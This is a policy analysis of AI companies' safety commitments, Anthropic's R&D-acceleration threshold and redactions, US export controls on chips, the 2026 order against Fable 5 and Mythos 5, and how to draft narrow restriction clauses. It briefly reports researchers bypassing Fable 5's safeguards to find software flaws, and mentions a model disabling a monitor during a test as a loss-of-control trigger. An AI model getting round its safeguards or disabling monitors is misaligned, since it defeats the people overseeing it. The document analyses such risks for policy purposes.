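A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. A model can cross this threshold if AI progress runs at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, automation is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling, and further acceleration seems likely.

Progress at twice the rate means two years' progress in one, not twice as much improvement. In the policy's example, a normal year multiplies the effective scale of a training run by nine, so a year at twice the rate multiplies it by 81.

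In its public August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would multiply the scale by about 76 instead of 81, a difference that nobody could measure reliably.

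In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not, so Anthropic's conclusion was reasonable. Omitting the admission that the factor might exceed two is harder to defend. That admission describes no training method, so it would have given competitors very little help, but it would have shown readers how close the decision was.

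Three months later Anthropic changed its answer. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through successive versions of the prospectus for the company's stock market listing. On 2 November the company warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and on 10 November it stated that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models. In the system card for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company said that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the company's overall progress.

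Whether the duty to delay now applies is therefore unclear. The threshold can be met by a general trend, but the duty depends on a particular model that exists or is imminent. The duty also requires clear evidence about competitors' future models. If Anthropic continues development at full speed, an outsider has at least four possible explanations to consider:

| Why Anthropic might continue | What would show it | What the public can see |
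|---|---|---|
| It has no highly capable model and none is imminent | Internal tests and forecasts | Conclusions, with important evidence redacted |
| It lacks clear evidence that competitors are far behind | What it knows about their unreleased models | A comparison, if Anthropic relies on one to justify going ahead, with possible redactions |
| It has a strong argument that the risk is contained | The full Risk Report | The redacted report |
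| The duty applies and it is ignoring it | All of these together | Much the same as in the other cases |

METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they cannot check the forecasts on which Anthropic based its November decision.

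A British House of Commons committee could not obtain them either. Its chair asked Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the full report in a reply dated 4 December, saying that the information was commercially very sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Committees usually publish their evidence, so refusing one is not unreasonable in itself, but the letter offered no confidential way for the committee to see the material.

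Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. But the duty in its policy covers development as well as deployment. White describes the company's recent steps as voluntary, which suggests that Anthropic does not think the clause requires them. Outsiders can't tell whether it was already obliged to do more.

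None of this is good evidence of bad faith. A company trying to avoid the trigger would be unlikely to announce that it had met the threshold, or to invite METR to look at its data. But it may be significant that Zinner found the announcement in a prospectus, where misleading investors can lead to lawsuits, and found no separate one in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

### The White House commitments study

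Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies accepted eight voluntary White House commitments on safety, security and public trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the companies' public documents showed that they were keeping the commitments.

They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company scored one point if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met an indicator, and zero otherwise. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis did not count. The average score was 53 per cent, and scores ranged from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI. The six highest-scoring companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

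Companies scored worst on the security of model weights. They averaged 17 per cent, or about eight points out of 48, and eleven scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish information, and some signatories mostly do not develop models. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a company may have security reasons not to describe how it protects its weights. Companies could therefore have received low scores whether they had good security and kept quiet about it or had done nothing.

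A company that publishes nothing and explains nothing may be evasive, but silence alone is not a pretext, because the company has not stated any reason. Its silence becomes more informative if it later cites security for withholding something that similar companies publish safely. Five companies scored points on weight security, so some disclosure about it is evidently possible. For example, a company can say that it monitors its staff for theft without telling a thief how the monitoring works.

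### The case for discretion

Companies have good reasons to want some freedom in both kinds of clause. A detailed account of a laboratory's security would help someone steal its models, and publishing the exact tests a safety filter uses would help people evade it. Disclosing how a company sped up its research could help a developer with weaker safeguards, even if it would also help a careful competitor.

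These dangers are a much better reason to withhold methods than to withhold conclusions. They are also a weaker reason to withhold evidence from a regulator that can keep it secret, as the European rules recognise. When the concern is that a competitor might catch up, a company would usually make the same redaction for commercial reasons as for safety, so readers can infer almost nothing about its motive from the redaction itself.

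Companies also argue that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. Anthropic revised its research threshold in April and again in July 2026. In the second revision, it clarified that constant or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI, and noted that the threshold had proved difficult to define precisely. The timing looks awkward because the change came a week before the date on which METR thinks the company may already have crossed the threshold. But Anthropic published the change with an explanation, and declared the threshold met four months later.

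Gallagher cites former White House adviser Dean Ball's argument that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements may be a strength, because policymakers can't yet know the best standards. She agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards, but objects to companies writing the standards that bind them. One of her examples is xAI, which set a deployment limit of 50 per cent on a test of how often a model lies. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The limit was precise, but it was little use because xAI could decide which models it covered.

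Strict rules can distort judgement too. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked dangerous abilities, because the alternative was a ruinous pause. He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Requiring a pause only when a company has a significant lead relieves some of this pressure, but it also tempts the company to find that competitors are close behind.

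Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, rejects the argument that competition leaves companies no choice. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he blames them for resisting regulation that would have bound everyone, and argues that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their promises into law. This is a fair criticism of the industry's past conduct, but it leaves open what an individual company should do while no such law exists. Amodei (2026) has since proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which White says include a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

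Even without such a law, neither the risk of theft nor the pace of change prevents Anthropic from saying whether it believes it has a significant lead. Its answer would reveal no training method. Answering might still be commercially awkward, because a company about to sell shares wants investors to think it is ahead, but its safety policy may require it to slow down if it is ahead.

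## Export controls: security powers used on AI chips and models

American companies may sell most of their products in most countries. Export controls are a security exception to that freedom, which the government invokes. In 2025 the United States used them to block sales of an AI chip to China, then agreed to allow the sales in return for a share of the revenue. In June 2026 it used them against a single developer, Anthropic, and two models became unavailable worldwide.

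### How dual-use controls work

A dual-use item has both civilian and military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as printed in the U.S. Code (2021), also counts uses in terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and law enforcement. A chip that trains a medical model can also help design a missile, so it easily qualifies as dual-use.

The Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled items, in consultation with the departments of State, Defense and Energy. An exporter checks whether its product is on the list and whether it needs a licence to sell to that country and customer. If it needs one, it applies to Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and the other three departments review the application. Commerce normally publishes changes to the list as regulations, so companies that sell the same item face the same rule.

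If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Canadian colleague, US law treats this as an export to Canada, known as a deemed export, even though the technology hasn't left the country. The rule doesn't apply if the colleague is an American citizen or permanent resident.

An is-informed letter is a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the US Commerce Department usually writes to a seller of chips or chipmaking equipment about particular customers, mostly in China, and often follows the letter with a public rule. The main advantage is speed, since a published proposal would give buyers months to stockpile. But a letter also lets the government choose which company to restrict, and nobody else may learn why.

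### When the item is already available abroad

Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition. Companies usually had to weaken it for foreign customers, so Netscape offered its web browser with 128-bit keys at home and 40-bit keys abroad. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, which made the domestic version 2⁸⁸ times harder to break by trying them all. But the mathematics was public, and companies in other countries sold strong encryption too. The controls therefore left ordinary foreign customers of American companies with the weak version without stopping a foreign spy agency from getting strong encryption elsewhere. The government dropped most of these restrictions in 2000.

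Foreign availability means that buyers can get a comparable product from another country. It is a useful test of whether a control is necessary, because outsiders can often assess it without knowing anyone's motives. If a control stops sales to 1,000 buyers, and 800 of them then find an equally good foreign product, it has kept the technology from only 200. In the 2018 Act, Congress accepted that controls by one country on widely available items are generally less effective, and told Commerce to set up a process for comparing foreign items with controlled ones.

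The foreign-availability check has limits. When President Clinton moved commercial encryption under the Commerce Department's rules in 1996, his order declared that exports could harm security even where comparable foreign products existed. This argument had some merit, because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, so weak American exports could still help American spies. But the order also declared that courts and the public could not examine foreign availability without exposing secrets, which removed the check in cases where the government was likely to fail it.

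In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, writes that strict controls on several technologies, including encryption, night-vision equipment and communications satellites, risked driving buyers to foreign alternatives. He is also wary of free exports, because products sold worldwide eventually reach hostile states.

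### Selling chips for a share of the revenue

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for Chinese customers, with performance just low enough to avoid the 2023 American export controls. In April 2025 the US government privately told the company that it needed a licence to export the H20 too, because of the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. By July officials had changed their minds. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales, and said he had first asked for 20. In December he announced that Nvidia could also sell approved Chinese customers the H200, whose peak processing speed is more than six times that of the H20. The government's share of revenue from those sales would be 25 per cent.

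The government argued partly from foreign availability. Officials described the H20 as an outdated chip and said that Chinese developers would otherwise buy from Huawei. They thought it safer for China to depend on American hardware, with the profits paying for American research. This argument is reasonable for the H20 but weaker for the H200, which was well ahead of the chips that China could make in large numbers.

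Critics in both parties replied that a payment doesn't make a chip less dangerous. The government should not have sold permission to export the chips if they threatened national security, and it had no reason to require a licence if they didn't.

That dilemma leaves out dangers that are real but small. Suppose officials think that selling a $10,000 chip would do $1,000 more harm than good. A 15 per cent share of the sale brings in $1,500, which outweighs that harm. If they put the net harm at $5,000, the same payment does not outweigh it. A payment is therefore compatible with a modest danger that officials were willing to accept in return for money, but hard to reconcile with a grave one. The higher rate for the stronger chip fits this explanation, but it fits ordinary bargaining over a more valuable product equally well.

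The government may also have decided to allow the sales anyway and treated the money as a bonus. In that case the payment is weak evidence of why it imposed the control in April, but it suggests that by August the licence requirement had become a way of collecting revenue. The European judges in *Merabishvili* described a similar change, in which officials imposed a restriction for a proper purpose and kept it for another.

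The more lasting problem is that a government has a reason to impose controls if it expects to be paid for lifting them. Here the government restricted a sale and then received money for lifting the restriction, whereas a government that uses the escape clause in Rosendorff and Milner's model incurs a penalty.

The law seems to forbid the government from granting export licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Under section 4815 of the U.S. Code, "no fee may be charged" in connection with an application for an export licence, and the Constitution bans taxes on exports. The government could argue that a share of later revenue isn't a fee for considering an application, or that the companies agreed to it freely, but neither argument is convincing if a company could not get the licence without agreeing to pay. Congress also limited the use of export control powers to a list of objectives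 that includes military superiority and technological leadership but not raising money. In August 2025 Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation to implement the 15 per cent share.

The arrangement became more formal in January 2026, when BIS published a rule allowing case-by-case review of licences for chips like the H200. The conditions included independent testing in the United States and a limit on volume. In the same week the president imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imports of such chips, exempting those that stayed in the country for American use. Since the chips come from Taiwan and have to pass through the United States for testing, the tariff has much the same economic effect as a charge on exports, but it is in a stronger legal position. The published conditions also improve on the private bargain, because testing and volume limits address the danger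 and a payment does not.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an is-informed letter. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg story reprinted as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement had no end date, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

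The letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. and took effect at once. It covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Checking the people who logged in would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that many businesses had built the models into their own software, so foreign employees might be using the models without knowing it.

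A report from researchers at Amazon prompted the order. They had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using its full hacking ability.

The two sides disagree about how much the bypass exposed, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that it had seen the technique find a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

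More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives soon asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic AI* (2026). On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether unrestricted models had the same ability, whether Commerce had tested every model against one standard, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the requirement.

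Five days later, Legion, an Anthropic customer, sued the US. Legion is an American company that makes software for lawyers, and it employs Canadian engineers who work from Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" in its complaint, quoted in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

The government first relaxed the order on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that over 100 American companies and federal agencies were listed. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day.

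By then Anthropic had trained a new filter. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it said that the filter stopped the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked more innocent coding requests. The company made four commitments as well:

- It will give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
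- It will quickly tell the government about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

It is unclear how many of these commitments were conditions for lifting the controls. In his letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate. Anthropic says that some of the commitments continue work it was already doing.

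### A law written for a different purpose

Lutnick relied on two provisions, and neither fits the order well. One is section 744.22 of the export regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) to keep American technology from foreign military intelligence services. The current text, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, names agencies in ten countries, including China, Russia and Iran. It lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching such an agency. Lutnick's order covered every foreigner, so Anthropic needed a licence even to serve a nurse in Denmark. Under this section, BIS presumes it will refuse a licence.

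The government can answer that a Chinese agent can open an account in Denmark, so a ban that covered only ten countries would be easy to evade. That argument would also justify a worldwide ban on almost any sensitive service sold online. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about military intelligence services, but calls the controls' worldwide reach unprecedented.

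The other provision, section 4817 of the U.S. Code, covers emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It seems more suitable because it expressly allows interim controls by letter. But it applies to technologies that several departments have identified together through a process that includes public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). Under section 4817, the Secretary must also consider the countries and users involved when setting the level of control, whereas the order treated all foreigners alike.

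Both provisions also apply only when there is an export. A Fable 5 user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Mayer Brown notes that BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

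Commerce could argue that access to a model is equivalent to exporting it, because access makes distillation possible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives a reason to doubt this. BIS treats sharing source code, which programmers write, with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, but this rule doesn't extend to object code, the version that computers run. Object code is exempt even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

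Using the wrong law is a sign of pretext, but a weak one in this case. Just Security suggests that without broader safety regulation, Commerce may have had no option except private orders to single companies. If so, even a sincerely worried official would have had to use a law written for another purpose. Suppose 80 per cent of genuine emergency orders and 95 per cent of pretextual ones would rest on an ill-fitting law. If the probability of a genuine reason starts at 50 per cent, the bad fit lowers it to about 46 per cent by Bayes' rule.

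The order borrowed export-control law, which cannot stop Americans from using a product at home. That probably also explains the order's oddest feature, which is that it left Americans at home unrestricted. If the danger was that criminals could get past the safeguards, American criminals could do so as well as foreign ones.

### Was the security reason a pretext?

The unequal treatment of similar models is better evidence. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities. Anthropic tested several of them and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, among others, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight models Anthropic tried could do the same. If Anthropic's findings are right, the order did not deny Chinese agencies any ability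 that the Amazon report had demonstrated.

However, Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they compare only what the bypass produced. Officials may have feared what it would produce next. If a bypass had opened up the model's full hacking ability, no foreign product would have been comparable. Foreign availability therefore depends on whether the controlled item is the demonstrated output or the whole model. Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal bypass, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, but expected that someone eventually would.

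OpenAI was under pressure too. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* noted that on the day Lutnick relaxed the order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. If Sacks is right, Anthropic received an order after refusing the kind of request that OpenAI accepted. The two companies would then have differed more in how much they cooperated than in how dangerous their models were, but a refusal is an ordinary reason for a government to move from asking to ordering.

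Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to a Reuters story in Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave no evidence for that risk and did not explain how a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards bore on it. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a single-source report that officials also worried about a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos. That worry would fit the military-intelligence provision much better than the bypass does. But Anthropic says officials never raised it, and a reason that surfaces only after the decision deserves less weight.

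Months before the June order, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. His reaction does not show why Lutnick acted, but it makes a mixed motive more plausible.

CEPA, a critic of the order, stresses that the government had reviewed and cleared Fable 5 before its launch, then disabled it within a day of a corporate complaint. A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that the government had approved the release. This evidence suggests a real security concern at least as much as it suggests an excuse to hurt the company. Officials looking for an excuse could have objected before the launch, and the Amazon report gave them new information, which explains why they changed their minds. Amazon is also a major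 investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate the danger.

The way the dispute ended also favours the security explanation. Officials met Anthropic's engineers almost daily, and the government lifted the order eighteen days after imposing it, once the company had a new filter. The published commitments cover testing and security, and none concerns surveillance or weapons. If the government had used the order to win the Pentagon's argument, it would have wanted commitments on those subjects.

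The security reason was therefore probably genuine, although the earlier quarrel may have made officials quicker to use such a harsh measure. It is much harder to show that the measure was necessary. The government could have ordered Anthropic to block the affected tasks until it had a better filter, and hundreds of millions of people could have kept using the model for everything else. According to Anthropic, government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to justify closing the model to the whole world while the company improved its safeguards.

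### Why courts can do little about it

American courts can normally overturn a federal agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act if it is arbitrary. The Supreme Court applied that kind of review in *Department of Commerce v. New York* when it rejected an official explanation that did not match the record. But Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export control decisions from the Act's chapter on judicial review, so a company that thinks an export order is a pretext cannot bring the type of claim that succeeded in that case.

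A challenger can still argue that the government exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion's lawsuit was therefore mainly about the meaning of words. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the order went beyond the export control statute. Legion also argued that access to a model isn't a release of technology. A court could decide both points without considering whether Fable 5 was dangerous or why Lutnick acted.

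The exemption goes back at least to the export law of 1979, which the National Academies described in 1991 as the only major law to exempt the Commerce Department from this kind of review. When that law lapsed, the government enforced the controls under an emergency powers statute that did not address judicial review. The D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court, looked to the Administrative Procedure Act to fill the gap. Congress restored the exemption in the 2018 Act.

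There is a decent argument for limiting judges' power to suspend export controls. The evidence is often secret, and a judge who suspends a control by mistake may do permanent harm, since nobody can recall a chip design that has already reached a foreign army. The argument about permanent harm is much weaker for a model that people use over the internet. If a judge restored access and new evidence of danger appeared, the company could cut it off again the same day, although it could not take back anything users had already learned or copied.

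The lack of review affects how companies respond. Anthropic publicly called the order disproportionate but complied, negotiated, and left the lawsuit to a customer. It had filed for a stock market listing and was valued at $965 billion in its last funding round, so even a successful case might have cost it more than a quick settlement. The day after Legion sued, The Star quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. The government lifted the controls a week later, sooner than most courts could have ruled.

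Other developers could see that they risked similar treatment. Under an executive order of 2 June, companies may choose to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. At the July hearing, a member of Congress asked Kessler whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow that path. The scheme is legally voluntary, but a company that declines risks an order it can hardly contest. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a limited release two weeks after Anthropic had to switch off its models.

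An agency that expects a judge to read its reasons has to write them down, with evidence, before it acts. Lutnick did not have to do this. Only members of Congress asked for his reasons in detail, and they would have had to pass a law to overrule him.

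## Writing an exception that is hard to abuse

Lutnick's order against Fable 5 had no end date, and members of Congress had to ask him what it would take to lift it. A company relying on the invented clause could restrict a customer just as loosely:

> The company will offer its models to all customers on equal terms, except where it considers a restriction necessary for safety or security.

The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards*, which has governed GATT's ordinary escape clause since 1995, already contains many parts of a better clause. It lets a country temporarily restrict imports if a surge of them seriously injures one of its industries or threatens to. It addresses a similar problem, because governments needed a way out of their promises but had good reason to overuse it. Some of its rules need changing for AI, because a fall in steel sales is a very different harm from a bioweapon.

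### Naming the danger and the threshold

A closed list of dangers should replace the words "safety or security". Alder's list might have four entries: help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people, working attacks on computer systems, theft of the model's weights, and a model that tries to escape its operators' control. Alder could then no longer claim that Birch's imitation of its coding assistant was a security matter. GATT's security exception has a list of this kind, and the United States lost five cases because its situation did not fit the list. The drawback is that a company may face a danger that nobody listed.

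Distillation raises both safety and commercial concerns, so a drafter would do better to ban it in a separate clause that openly protects the company's business. Alder would then not have to claim that every copy of its model is dangerous in order to forbid copying.

A list alone would still let Alder act on a slight danger, since almost any capable model helps attackers a little. The clause also needs a measurable threshold, which Alder sets before it knows whom the restriction will affect. The threshold might be twenty-five malicious requests a month from a single account or, for a new model, a certain score on a test of writing exploits. If Alder could set the threshold later, it could look up how many malicious requests Birch had sent and choose a limit just below that number.

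Company safety policies are a partial model for this. METR found that early policies set out in advance the conditions for halting, and scheduled tests during training, before deployment and after it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) calls on OpenAI to go further by setting measurable thresholds that outsiders can enforce, and by promising to tell the authorities when a model crosses one.

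Under the WTO agreement, a government must base a claimed threat on facts, not on "allegation, conjecture or remote possibility". It also may not blame imports for damage that something else caused. By that rule, Alder could not hold Birch responsible for a rise in attacks that came through Cedar. But someone drafting an AI commitment should leave out the words "remote possibility", because a small chance of a very large disaster may be the best reason a company ever has for a restriction.

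The main problem with a measurable threshold is that nobody can yet measure some of the dangers. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for testing whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies publish test scores, but training may only have taught the models to do well on the tests.

Lawmakers have sometimes used training compute as an easily measured stand-in for danger. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk when developers use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, and SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶. The number of operations is hard to dispute, but it only loosely measures how dangerous a model is. For loss of control, a documented event, such as a model disabling a monitor during a test, would be a better trigger.

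### Restricting as little as possible, and everyone alike

Deleting "it considers" from the invented clause would let a reviewer apply the necessity test, which stops a company from using a small danger to justify cutting a customer off completely.

The WTO agreement also sets a floor that AI drafters could copy. A government that limits the quantity of imports may not push them below their average over the last three representative years without a clear justification. For an AI company, the floor could be every service unrelated to the listed danger. Birch would keep its ordinary coding help while Alder blocked malicious code, unless Alder could show that a partial block would fail.

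Narrow restrictions require Alder to build and run filters, and some attackers will get through them. Alder also needs time to find out how narrow a restriction can be, so it should be able to suspend an account completely for a few days while it investigates.

Equal treatment stops Alder from barring Birch while sparing Cedar. The agreement requires a government to apply a safeguard to a product "irrespective of its source", but it allows two departures. One is that a government must exempt a developing country that supplies no more than 3 per cent of the imports, as long as all such countries together supply no more than 9 per cent. An AI company should not copy this exemption, because a small customer might be building a weapon.

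The other departure, which is more useful, lets a government give some countries a smaller share of a quota if their exports have risen disproportionately. The government must first consult the other members and show a WTO committee that the rise was disproportionate. It can't act on a mere threat or extend the measure beyond its first period. Alder could likewise treat Birch more harshly than Cedar if Birch's own record was worse, but it would need better evidence than for treating them equally, and the harsher treatment would have to end sooner.

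The burden of equal treatment is mostly administrative. Alder has to open its security audit to every customer, including competitors that would like to learn how its safeguards work.

### Reasons, notice and records

A company that restricts a customer's access should give written reasons on the same day, stating the danger, the threshold and what the customer can do to regain access. This prevents secret restrictions and makes it harder for the company to change its explanation later.

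Under the WTO agreement, a government must investigate before it imposes a safeguard, let importers and exporters respond to one another's evidence, and publish its findings. It must also notify the WTO when it opens the investigation, when it finds injury and when it decides to act. In an emergency it can act on a preliminary finding, but it must still notify the WTO first.

Forethought proposed something similar after the silent restriction in Fable 5. AI companies would pledge not to use hidden measures that weaken or change a model's answers under certain conditions. They would disclose any other conditional measures prominently rather than in an obscure section of a system card. Employees who discovered a breach could reasonably blow the whistle. Forethought also suggests that companies publish standards for the whole system, including any filters around the model. A drafter should adopt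 this last suggestion, because a promise about the model alone would not have covered Fable 5's filter.

The reasons a party gives can help an attacker. The agreement protects confidential information but lets the authorities ask for a public summary. If they find the secrecy unjustified and the party still refuses to publish a summary, they may disregard the information unless other sources confirm it. An AI clause could use the same rule. Alder could keep its detection methods from Birch, but if it refused without good reason to summarise a piece of evidence, that evidence would not count in its favour.

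The company should also preserve its test results, drafts and internal messages about the decision, so that it can't lose the evidence before anyone asks for it. The agreement has no comparable rule, so SB 53 is the better example. It requires developers to keep redacted information for five years. Storage is cheap, but staff may write less candidly if they expect an outsider to read their messages. Any notes on how to attack the model also need good protection.

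### An end date

Without an end date, a restriction can outlast the danger because nobody gets round to lifting it. The WTO agreement limits an emergency safeguard to 200 days and an ordinary one to four years. A government can extend an ordinary safeguard to eight years in total, but only if it shows that the safeguard is still necessary and that the protected industry is adjusting to competition. If a safeguard will last more than a year, the government must loosen it at regular intervals and may not make it stricter after extending it.

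The agreement also stops a government from letting a safeguard lapse and immediately imposing it again. After a three-year safeguard, for example, the country must generally wait three more years before protecting the same product, according to the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*.

Some of these trade rules suit AI badly. Four years is too long to restrict a model that may be obsolete in one. An absolute limit is also wrong for some dangers, such as a bioweapon, because people cannot adjust to them the way an industry adjusts to imports. A compulsory gap between restrictions would be dangerous for the same reason. A better rule is a short period, perhaps 90 days, which the company can renew any number of times if it brings new proof each time.

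The requirement that the industry be adjusting does have a good equivalent. To renew a restriction, the company should have to show that it has been working on a milder measure, such as a better filter or an audit. Otherwise, if the restriction is profitable, the company has no reason to solve the problem.

Renewing restrictions takes a lot of work if there are many of them. A company that had suspended 1,000 accounts and had to justify each suspension every 90 days would face about 4,000 decisions a year. Most of those customers would probably be criminals or people who had lost interest, so the reviewer could examine only the renewals that a customer contests.

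### If it is too dangerous for others, it is too dangerous for the company

Another rule would bar a company from using a capability for a given purpose while it withholds that capability from others as too dangerous for that purpose. This would prevent the company from citing danger to keep a valuable tool to itself.

The tool can be very valuable. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export* reports that Anthropic employees informally guessed that Mythos had made their research about four times faster, while the researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated 1.55 times. At Greenblatt's rate, the 63 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 would have given Anthropic about 35 extra days of research. The real advantage was probably smaller, because Anthropic's staff could otherwise have used an older model.

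Private use can also be dangerous. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing before release makes sense for products that mainly put the buyer at risk, such as cars and toys, but is not enough for AI. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that companies have often lacked internal safeguards. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, wants the law to cover risky private uses as well as public releases.

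The question became urgent in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that people in and around Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

#### The 2026 proposals

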